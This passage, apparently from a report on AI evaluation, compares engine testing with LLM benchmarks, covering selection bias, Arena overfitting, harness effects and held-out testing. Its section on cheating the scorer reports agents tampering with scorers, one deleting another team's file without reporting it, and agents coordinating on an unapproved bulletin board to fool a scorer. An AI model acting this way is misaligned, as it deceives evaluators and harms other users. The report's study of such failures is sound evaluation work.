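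Luck matters more when there are fewer votes. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model, Aya-Vision-8B, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena correctly answers that the margins of error overlap, so the scores are no evidence of a difference in quality, but a company could still have published the higher score. The margins of roughly 20 points imply a standard error of about 11, so the highest score among 27 identical copies would be about 22 points too high on average.

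LMArena also argues that private testing helps companies find their best model, and that any luck in a model's score disappears as new votes arrive after release. Both points are reasonable, but new votes from the same site can't remove an advantage that comes from suiting that site's users.

Both sides have a stake in the dispute. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which enters its own models on the leaderboard, and LMArena was defending its product. The two sides also disagree about access. Singh and colleagues say only a few companies knew they could test many versions, while LMArena says its policy had been public since March 2024 and any developer could do so.

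The parallel with engine testing is very close because the statistics are the same, but the evidence for large distortions is much weaker. Singh and colleagues counted the private versions but couldn't see their final scores, so nobody outside the companies and LMArena can work out how much Meta gained.

The effect also depends on how similar the versions are. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (Yang and Chen, 2026) calculates how many hidden versions would have to be tested before luck could explain a published lead. If the versions tend to do well on the same questions, their errors are correlated, and testing more of them inflates the best score less. In the simplest case, where every pair has the same correlation r, the bias from picking the best version is multiplied by √(1 − r).

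Yang and Chen measured the correlation between overall scores for one family of models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. It was 0.46 when they resampled individual questions and 0.92 when they resampled whole subjects. The corresponding factors are 0.73 and 0.28, so the score of the best of 27 equally good versions would be about 1.5 standard errors too high in the first case and 0.6 in the second. The same family can look vulnerable to this error or fairly safe from it, depending on whether the test is meant to represent other questions or other subjects.

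Many published leads are too small to be statistically reliable, even without hidden versions. Yang and Chen examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, and found no statistical support for the lead in 391 of them. Neighbouring models are the hardest to separate, so this doesn't mean the whole ranking is unreliable. The Swedish chess list had the same problem with small leads in 1996.

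### Training on the test's own questions

Singh and colleagues also tested whether a model can become better at Chatbot Arena without becoming better in general. They trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in the share of training data that came from the Arena. They then had another language model compare each copy's answers with those of Llama 3.1 8B on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult Arena prompts. They also gave all three copies the MMLU test.

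| Share of Arena data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The improvement on ArenaHard corresponds to about 200 Elo, while the MMLU score fell slightly. This fits the definition of overfitting to the harness.

However, practice in answering people's requests may make a model more useful without teaching it more of the academic facts that MMLU tests. A better test would use open-ended requests from people who don't use the Arena. If the gain disappeared there too, the case for overfitting would be much stronger.

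LMArena objects that ArenaHard differs from the Arena because it has fixed prompts and no human voters. Singh and colleagues chose it because its ranking of models correlates 98.6% with the Arena's. But that correlation comes from existing models and might not hold for models trained specifically on Arena data. Similarly, the old chess test sets could rank programs well until someone tuned a program on them.

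The experiment is good evidence that training a small model on Arena data can produce large, specialised gains. It doesn't show how much of any frontier model's score comes from such training.

Arena scores may also depend on which models remain in the pool, as ratings on the Computer Go Server did. Singh and colleagues found that 205 of 243 public models had almost stopped appearing in contests, although the site listed only 47 as retired. Meanwhile, users' requests had changed, with the share in Russian rising from 1% in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024.

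One simulation used four models whose relative strength depended on the task. One model beat another 90% of the time on the first task but only 20% on the second. Changing the mix of tasks halfway through and retiring one model at the same time changed the final ranking. This shows that the problem can occur, but the win rates were invented, so we can't use the result to estimate how many real rankings are wrong.

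### One model in two setups

The best-documented case of a score that depends on the setup comes from ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize's benchmark in which models play unfamiliar games and have to work out the rules. In ARC Prize's standard setup, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. A second setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations so the model can continue its earlier work.

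ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives both results for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. A November post by the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, gives figures for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, quoting ARC Prize. Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (2026) gives the result for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted for OpenAI's models |
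|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | – |

In the standard setup, Claude Fable 5.2 leads GPT-6.2 Astra by almost nine points. Comparing OpenAI's best figure with Anthropic's standard one would instead put GPT-6.2 Astra 21 points ahead.

GPT-6 Astra's run cost about $19,000 with the adapter and $26,000 without it, so more computing doesn't explain the difference. Leaked games don't explain it either, because ARC Prize used its semi-private set both times.

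OpenAI had complained about the standard setup before. According to its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored three times its official result when it could keep its reasoning and condense long conversations. It solved all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had passed the first.

Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scores 99.95% with Strands' own software, compared with 30.16% on the leaderboard. This is weaker evidence because Strands ran the test itself, possibly on different games from the leaderboard's, and was promoting the software.

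Identical test conditions don't necessarily suit every model equally. OpenAI's models can normally build on their earlier reasoning, but the standard setup removes most of it. This resembles the dispute over AlphaZero's first match, where the fixed time per move made Stockfish's time management useless.

A large difference in scores between setups isn't necessarily overfitting, because the adapted score may better predict the performance OpenAI's customers get if they use the model with those settings. It would be misleading if OpenAI presented that score as the result of the standard test, but ARC Prize published both figures for GPT-6 Astra on launch day, as The Next Web reports in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

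The adapted setup also leaves almost no room to measure progress. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, the score rose by 0.1 points in the adapted setup and by 7.6 in the standard one. Balanced chess openings cause the same problem when two strong engines draw nearly every game.

### Benchmarks and office work

Epoch AI, which researches AI progress, has tested whether models with similar benchmark scores do equally good work. Its Capabilities Index combines results from many benchmarks into one number. For a separate test, its staff collected tasks from their own jobs, such as designing charts, analysing data and planning research, and graded the models' work by the standards they apply to employees.

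*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported the first results in October. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with an average of 65% each, where 100% would mean that Epoch could hand over the work. Their index scores had pointed to a close result, with 166 points for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1 (Lee, *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*).

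*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found a different result for the next pair of models. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tied at the top of the index. None of the six models Hong tested met the standard for an employee.

The 17-point gap is large, but the October test had only 11 tasks. If the difference between two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the average over 11 tasks would have a standard error of 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would then be unlikely to arise by chance, but its true size could be anything from a few points to about 30.

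The result also doesn't explain why the two models differ. Hong and colleagues give three general reasons why benchmarks diverge from real work. Many benchmarks compare new models with old ones instead of with people, and many include only tasks that are easy to grade. The third reason, and the only one that is overfitting, is that companies sometimes train models for the benchmark.

The models' particular strengths could also explain the gap. A single index doesn't show such differences. In Lee's figures, GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall but three points behind in software engineering.

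The other model did better on another benchmark based on professional work. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first across 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and finance, but rates it poorly at software engineering. If GPT-6.2 Astra had simply overfitted to benchmarks, it should have done badly on these tasks too, unless OpenAI had also prepared for that kind of work. It seems more likely that the two models are good at different things.

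The parallel with engines is therefore only moderate. Engines are both built and tested to win games, so a developer can change the time control or the opponent and measure how much of a gain remains. But Epoch compared two finished models from different companies. Stronger evidence of overfitting would come from comparing one model before and after its developer tuned it for a benchmark, with Epoch's tasks as the outside check.

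Even the harness of work tasks changes over time. Epoch dropped a simple chart-making task once Fable 5.1 could do it acceptably on most first tries. Removing tasks that models can do lowers the average, so models could improve from one round to the next without raising the score.

### Cheating the scorer

An agent can also raise its score without doing the task. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, calls this reward hacking. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, the reward hacking rate is the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary. One agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still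 using, and didn't report it.

| Model | Developer | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The order of the best models is uncertain because each rate has a large margin of error. According to Faisal, the true rate for Claude Opus 5.5 could be anywhere from 1.2% to 7.8%. But the difference between the top and the bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

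The UK's AI Security Institute also found cheating in all its capability evaluations, according to its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Its cybersecurity tests ask a model to break into a simulated system and find a hidden string. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models tested, from OpenAI and Anthropic, tried shortcuts or forbidden actions, with a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

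Faisal describes a more extreme case from July 2026. About 1,200 OpenAI agents taking part in ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, were supposed to be isolated from one another, but they exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Cheating can change a ranking. Suppose one model solves 62% of tasks honestly and never cheats, while another solves 60% honestly and cheats successfully on a tenth of the rest. The second model scores 64% and ranks higher. Gray Swan's cheating rates can't be used to correct real benchmark scores, because the opportunities to cheat differ from test to test.

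Statistical overfitting is a different problem from cheating. An overfitted chess engine wins its test games by the rules, and the tester's mistake is to expect the same gain elsewhere. A cheating agent gets credit for work it hasn't done. A tester can often discover cheating by reading the record of a single run, but can detect overfitting only by comparing scores under different conditions. New questions help against overfitting, but an agent that tampers with the scorer can do so on those too.

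Both can arise because training that rewards a high score favours anything that raises it, including exploiting flaws in the scoring. The Go adversary that learned the gift attack also learned to drag out games until the software stopped them and scored the board as it stood. This is a close parallel, but an agent with access to files and a network has many more ways to interfere with its test than a chess or Go engine, which can only choose moves.

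### Leaked and repeated questions

A model can do well on a benchmark because it saw the answers in its training data or found them during the test. The US standards agency NIST calls the second case solution contamination, meaning that an agent uses information it wouldn't have in the situation the test imitates.

NIST's example comes from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark in which agents fix real bugs in open-source software. Programmers have already fixed these bugs, so an agent that can access the existing fix can look it up instead of working it out. NIST searched records of past runs with an automated tool, and people checked each case of successful cheating that NIST reports. The tool may have missed some cases, so the figures are better evidence that cheating occurs than of how often it occurs.

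Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-question conversations that Cohere's models had received through Chatbot Arena. Of the prompts from December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025, or 9% counting near-copies, so a company that had the December prompts already had some of the prompts used to test models in January.

The direct benefit of preparing for repeated prompts is limited, though. If a model that normally wins half its votes won every vote on the 9% of prompts that repeat, its score would rise to 54.5%, a gain of about 31 Elo. That is enough to pass several rivals on a crowded leaderboard, but much larger gains would have to come from learning what kinds of requests and answers the site's users prefer.

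The clearest test for mathematics is *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), in which Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote new problems to match GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Several model families scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, but the frontier models of the time showed little sign of overfitting. Those models are now old, and the result may not hold for harder mathematics benchmarks or later training methods.

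Benchmarks have faults other than leaked answers. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Epoch reviewed eight benchmarks in October 2026. It graded one as verified and three as flawed. It couldn't judge the other four because too little about them had been published for an outsider to check them. These grades don't measure how many answers had leaked.

Leaked answers are the closest equivalent to the prepared lines in M-Chess's opening book. M-Chess's score was 34 percentage points lower against newer versions of its rivals. Zhang and colleagues made the same kind of comparison, using new problems instead of new opponents, and found a much smaller drop.

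### Why reused tests can still rank models correctly

Each reuse of a test should in theory make its results less reliable. Image recognition was a good field in which to check this, because researchers had compared models on the same test images for years. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Benjamin Recht and colleagues (2019) collected new test images by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new ImageNet images, but the models stayed in almost the same order.

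Each point gained on the old images corresponded to slightly more than a point on the new ones. If years of reuse had caused the drop, later models should have lost more of their advantage on the new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were probably a little harder.

Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues (2019) reached a similar conclusion in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They studied more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle, where entrants see their scores on one part of the test data during the competition and on the rest only at the end. Most of the competitions showed little sign of substantial overfitting to the first part.

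These studies are good evidence that selecting models on a reused test often does less damage than it could in theory. One likely reason is that competing models make many of the same mistakes, so their scores differ less by chance, as in Yang and Chen's calculation.

Frontier models learn from huge amounts of text that may include the test questions, whereas image classifiers in 2019 normally trained on images separate from the test set. Agents can also interfere with the scoring, which an image classifier can't do. The 2019 studies are therefore better evidence about picking the best of many versions than about leaks or cheating.

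The recent evidence on language models is less direct. Singh and colleagues found a large gain that didn't carry over to MMLU, but they had deliberately trained a small model on Arena data. Epoch's index matched the results on its work tasks in October but not in November. A closer equivalent of Recht's study would test many current models on a new version of a heavily used benchmark, written by the same procedure, and check whether the newest models' scores drop the most.

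OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem about networks. That result doesn't depend on a reused test, and nobody had a solution that could have leaked into the model's training data. The same model scored very low on ARC-AGI-3 in the standard setup, so a benchmark can understate a model's abilities as well as overstate them.

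## Which engine-testing practices could carry over to model evaluation

Fishtest limits how often an author may retry an idea, and it judges every patch on new games. Developers of language models could borrow such safeguards, but some would be expensive or less effective because benchmarks differ from chess matches.

### How benchmarks differ from games

The rules of chess settle who won a game, but a benchmark's answer key can be wrong, and its errors can hide real differences between models. *LLM Olympiad* (Cruz and Aji, 2026) gives an example from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 405B made the same number of errors on the original set, but Llama made eight times as many as Claude on a corrected version.

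New games are also easy to generate. Fishtest can play another 10,000 when a result is unclear, but a 500-question benchmark has no new questions left once a model has answered them all. Rerunning the model gives a more precise estimate of its performance on those questions, but not on similar ones. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* treats these as two different kinds of accuracy.

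When two versions of an engine play each other, repeating each opening with colours reversed cancels some of the luck. Giving two models the same questions has a similar effect. Suppose two models each have a true accuracy of 70%, and are either both right or both wrong on 85% of questions. On 500 shared questions, the difference between their scores has a standard error of √(0.15/500), or 1.7 percentage points, compared with 2.9 if each model answered a separate set. Reducing the 95% margin of error to one point would still take nearly 5,800 shared questions.

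An engine only has to win, but people want many different things from a model. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government bodies from nine countries and the EU, gives an example in its guidance for outside evaluators, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). A company that uses a model to screen job applicants may care most about not missing good candidates, or about rejecting unqualified ones. Any fixed harness therefore covers a smaller share of what matters for a model than for an engine.

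### The best of 20 variants

Suppose a laboratory tests 20 variants of a model on the same 500 questions and publishes the best score. Each variant would get 70% right on an unlimited supply of similar questions. Each score has a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3/500) = 0.0205, or about 2 percentage points.

If the variants' errors are independent, the highest of the 20 scores will be 1.87 standard errors too high on average. The laboratory should therefore expect to publish a score of about 73.8%, which is 3.8 points too high.

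Errors on shared questions are not independent, though. If the benchmark happens to contain many questions that this kind of model finds easy, all 20 scores rise together, which doesn't help any one variant to win. Only luck that differs between variants can do that. By Yang and Chen's rule, the overstatement shrinks by a factor of √(1 − r), and for equally accurate variants,

1 − r = (share of questions on which they disagree) / (2 × 0.7 × 0.3)

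*Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (Mania, Miller and colleagues, 2019) measured such agreement for 66 image classifiers. Pairs agreed on 85% of images on average, compared with the 62% expected if their errors were independent. At 85% agreement, 1 − r is 0.15/0.42 = 0.36, and the overstatement in the example falls to 2.3 points. Variants of a single model may agree more often.

| Agreement between variants | Correlation r | Overstatement, best of 5 | Overstatement, best of 20 |
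|---|---|---|---|
| 58% (independent errors) | 0 | 2.4 points | 3.8 points |
| 85% | 0.64 | 1.4 points | 2.3 points |
| 95% | 0.88 | 0.8 points | 1.3 points |

The example is close to a worst case. In simulations reported in *Valuing Winners* (2026), this bias was largest with small samples and near-ties. When the variants really differ, choosing the best score also brings a real gain. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula for the part that is luck:

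expected overstatement = κ × e² / √(s² + e²)

Here s is the standard deviation of the variants' true accuracies, e is the standard deviation of the luck that differs between them, and κ is 1.87 for 20 variants. With 85% agreement, e is about 1.2 points. If s is 1 point, the winner scores about 3 points above the average variant, of which 1.2 come from higher true accuracy and 1.8 from luck. The laboratory is right to choose the winner but shouldn't publish its winning score.

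Testing the winner on 500 new questions removes the bias, because its luck on the old ones doesn't carry over. In the original example, its expected score on the new questions is 70%. That score still has a standard error of 2 points, and the bias returns if the laboratory retests several variants and again publishes the best result.

### Counting and limiting attempts

Counting attempts requires only a log of every variant and its score. Readers who know the number of variants and roughly how often the variants agree can estimate the overstatement. Limiting the number of attempts reduces the overstatement only modestly, and the laboratory may miss a better variant. At 85% agreement, cutting the attempts from 20 to 5 lowers the overstatement from 2.3 to 1.4 points.

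These figures assume that the laboratory fixed all its variants in advance. If it uses each score to design the next variant, the overstatement can grow much faster. Hu and Tang tested this with small language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model wrote four new versions, scored them on a set of questions and kept the best one if it beat the current instructions. After up to 20 rounds on the same 16 questions, the final score was 13 to 20 points above the accuracy on 600 held-out questions. With 256 questions instead of 16, the gap was 1 to 5 points. A larger test can therefore protect against repeated tries better than a modest limit on the number of tries.

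The International Network tells evaluators to record which settings they tried and discarded, but doesn't limit how many they can try. ARC Prize comes closer to setting a limit. According to its testing policy, its evaluations are not a development tool, and companies should not expect repeated rounds of feedback for improving a model. Only the owner of a hidden test can enforce such a rule, because a laboratory can run a public benchmark in private as often as it likes.

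### A separate test for the published score

The International Network recommends dividing a benchmark into three parts: two to five questions for first experiments, roughly 70 to 80% for tuning prompts and settings, and the remaining 20 to 30% only for the published result. The percentages are a rule of thumb. With 500 questions, this leaves 100 to 150 for the result, which gives a standard error of about 4 points at 70% accuracy. The split removes the bias from tuning and reporting on the same questions, but it doubles the random error compared with using all 500, so a small benchmark also needs more questions.

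A small set of new questions can expose a badly inflated gain. Hu and Tang scored the starting and current instructions on 64 new questions, which took a tenth as many evaluations as the tuning. This removed the average bias and reduced the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points, which is still too large to confirm a small improvement.

Hu and Tang also tried something like Fishtest's two stages. Their program chose the best instructions on half the questions and accepted them only if they also beat the current ones on the other half. With 16 questions in total, the final instructions were 1.6 points worse than without the second stage, with a standard error of 1.2, likely because eight questions are too few either to choose instructions or to confirm the choice. Fishtest avoids this problem by playing new games for each stage.

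Evaluators can also use the same set of questions for both tuning and scoring. In *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) repeatedly split a set of questions at random, used one half to weight the candidate prompts and the other to score them, and averaged the results. They tested this on mathematics and law questions with 11 open models. The winning prompt's own score was on average 1 to 3 points above their reference value. In one of four comparisons, that score correctly indicated whether tuning had helped in 15 of 44 cases, while repeated splitting was right in 42. The comparison favours repeated splitting because the reference value uses the same weighting rule.

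A reporting set also has to stay secret. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 tasks each for the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark. One is only "semi-private", because testing a commercial model means sending it the tasks over the internet. ARC Prize requires companies not to keep this data, but acknowledges that some may leak. It releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year.

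*Double Blind Evals* (2026) proposes that the evaluator send its encrypted questions, and the laboratory its model's encrypted weights, to secure hardware that keeps each side's secrets from the other. The laboratory would have to trust that hardware with its weights. NIST already tests volunteers' models on hidden data in a closed environment, but according to its *AITE FAQs*, the first tasks concern quantum dots, genomics and video, not general language use.

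Keeping test questions hidden makes results harder to check. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) argues that outsiders can't reproduce the scores and must trust everyone who handles the questions. One compromise is to publish half the questions and compare a model's scores on the two halves. ARC Prize makes a similar comparison before verifying outside submissions, and for ARC-AGI-2 the public and semi-private scores can differ by at most 3 points. But a score near 70% on 120 tasks has a standard error of about 4 points, so an honest submission could easily fail by chance.

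Cruz and Aji propose keeping the tasks secret only until the test is over. Each laboratory would submit one frozen model before seeing the tasks. The organisers would then run all the models in the same harness and publish everything. Testing all models in one event also addresses a concern raised in *Benchmarking is Broken* (2025), that a company can learn from an earlier model's test before submitting the next one. The proposal resembles TCEC's Superfinal, which uses new openings each time. But experts would have to write new tasks for every event, and differences in difficulty would make scores from different years hard to compare.

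### Other prompts, tools and time limits

Fishtest tests each patch at two time controls. A comparable check on a model would have to vary the prompts, tools and time limits. Testing every combination of three prompts, two sets of tools and three time limits would take 18 runs. If each run cost $19,000, as GPT-6 Astra's cheaper run on ARC-AGI-3 did, the total would be about $340,000. Changing one condition at a time would take only six runs but could miss problems that appear only when conditions are combined.

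ARC Prize already uses some of these practices. It uses two setups for ARC-AGI-3 and often repeats tests at several levels of reasoning effort. Its policy limits a run to $10,000, though both of GPT-6 Astra's published runs cost more.

Cruz and Aji want a single harness for all models so that differences in scores come only from the models. But a harness can suit one model better than another, as the ARC-AGI-3 results suggest. The International Network says evaluators should always score answers in the same way, but may adapt prompts and settings to each model when measuring its best performance.

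### Stopping early and choosing questions

Sequential testing can offset some of these extra runs by ending evaluations early. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) check the results after each batch of questions and stop once they are clear enough. Repeated checks raise the risk of a false result by chance, so each check has to meet a stricter threshold than a single test would.

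In a trial of sequential testing on records from 206 models that answer questions about images, stopping at a margin of error of 2.5 points saved 80% of the cost. In head-to-head comparisons, the method usually saved at least 60% when two models were more than 2 points apart. Pairs less than 1.2 points apart usually needed the whole benchmark, and about a quarter of the 1,000 pairs remained too close to separate. Sequential testing is therefore most useful for rejecting weak variants early and least useful for ranking closely matched models at the top of a leaderboard.

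Adaptive testing saves questions by choosing each one according to the model's earlier answers. In the method described in *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a model of ability θ answers a question of difficulty β correctly with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The method picks questions that the model has close to a 50% chance of answering correctly. These are the most informative for the same reason that games between equally strong engines are. The best questions therefore change as a model improves. In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025), the most informative questions in one benchmark went from very easy to very hard during training.

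Adaptive testing makes scores harder to compare, because each model answers different questions. The comparison depends on difficulty estimates from earlier models, and those estimates may be wrong for a new model with different strengths. An adaptive test reveals fewer hidden questions per run, but it may use the most informative ones so often that they leak first.

### Outside comparators

Leaderboards already compare models from many companies, so model developers have more outside systems to test against than an engine developer who tests only against the previous version. Comparisons with people are less common. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, at least two independent participants beat each game in the benchmark. The games varied in difficulty, and all ten participants beat one while only six of twelve beat another.

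Human comparisons are expensive for professional work because evaluators have to pay experts to do the tasks or grade the results. Evaluators often use a language model as the grader instead. This creates much the same risk as testing an engine against a single opponent, because a developer can tune a model to the grader's preferences. The International Network recommends checking automatic graders against human judgements on a sample of answers, and suggests using several graders.

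### Paying someone to attack the finished model

Researchers found KataGo's weakness with ring-shaped groups of stones by training an adversary against it. An attacker could similarly search a finished language model for questions that people find easy and the model gets wrong, or for ways to fool the scorer. The attacker would need access to the model, a budget, permission to publish, and a definition of success agreed in advance. The developer should pay for another attack after any repair, since the repaired Go programs resisted the old attacks but lost to new ones.

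The attacks on KataGo used a fraction of the compute that went into training it. Using the same fraction to attack a frontier model would be very expensive, but people can also attack a language model by hand, without training anything.

Safety evaluators already attack models' safeguards, a practice called red-teaming. The International Network leaves this out of its guidance on automated tests. For tests of ordinary abilities, Cruz and Aji point to Dynabench, a project that collects new test questions by having people try to make a current model fail. They also want the organisers of their proposed event to look for scoring loopholes before using a task.

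Attacks are a poor way to rank models because the results depend on the attacker's skill and budget. A failed attack is also weak evidence of safety, since a better attacker might succeed. When an attack does succeed, the developer gets a specific failure to fix and examples for testing later versions.
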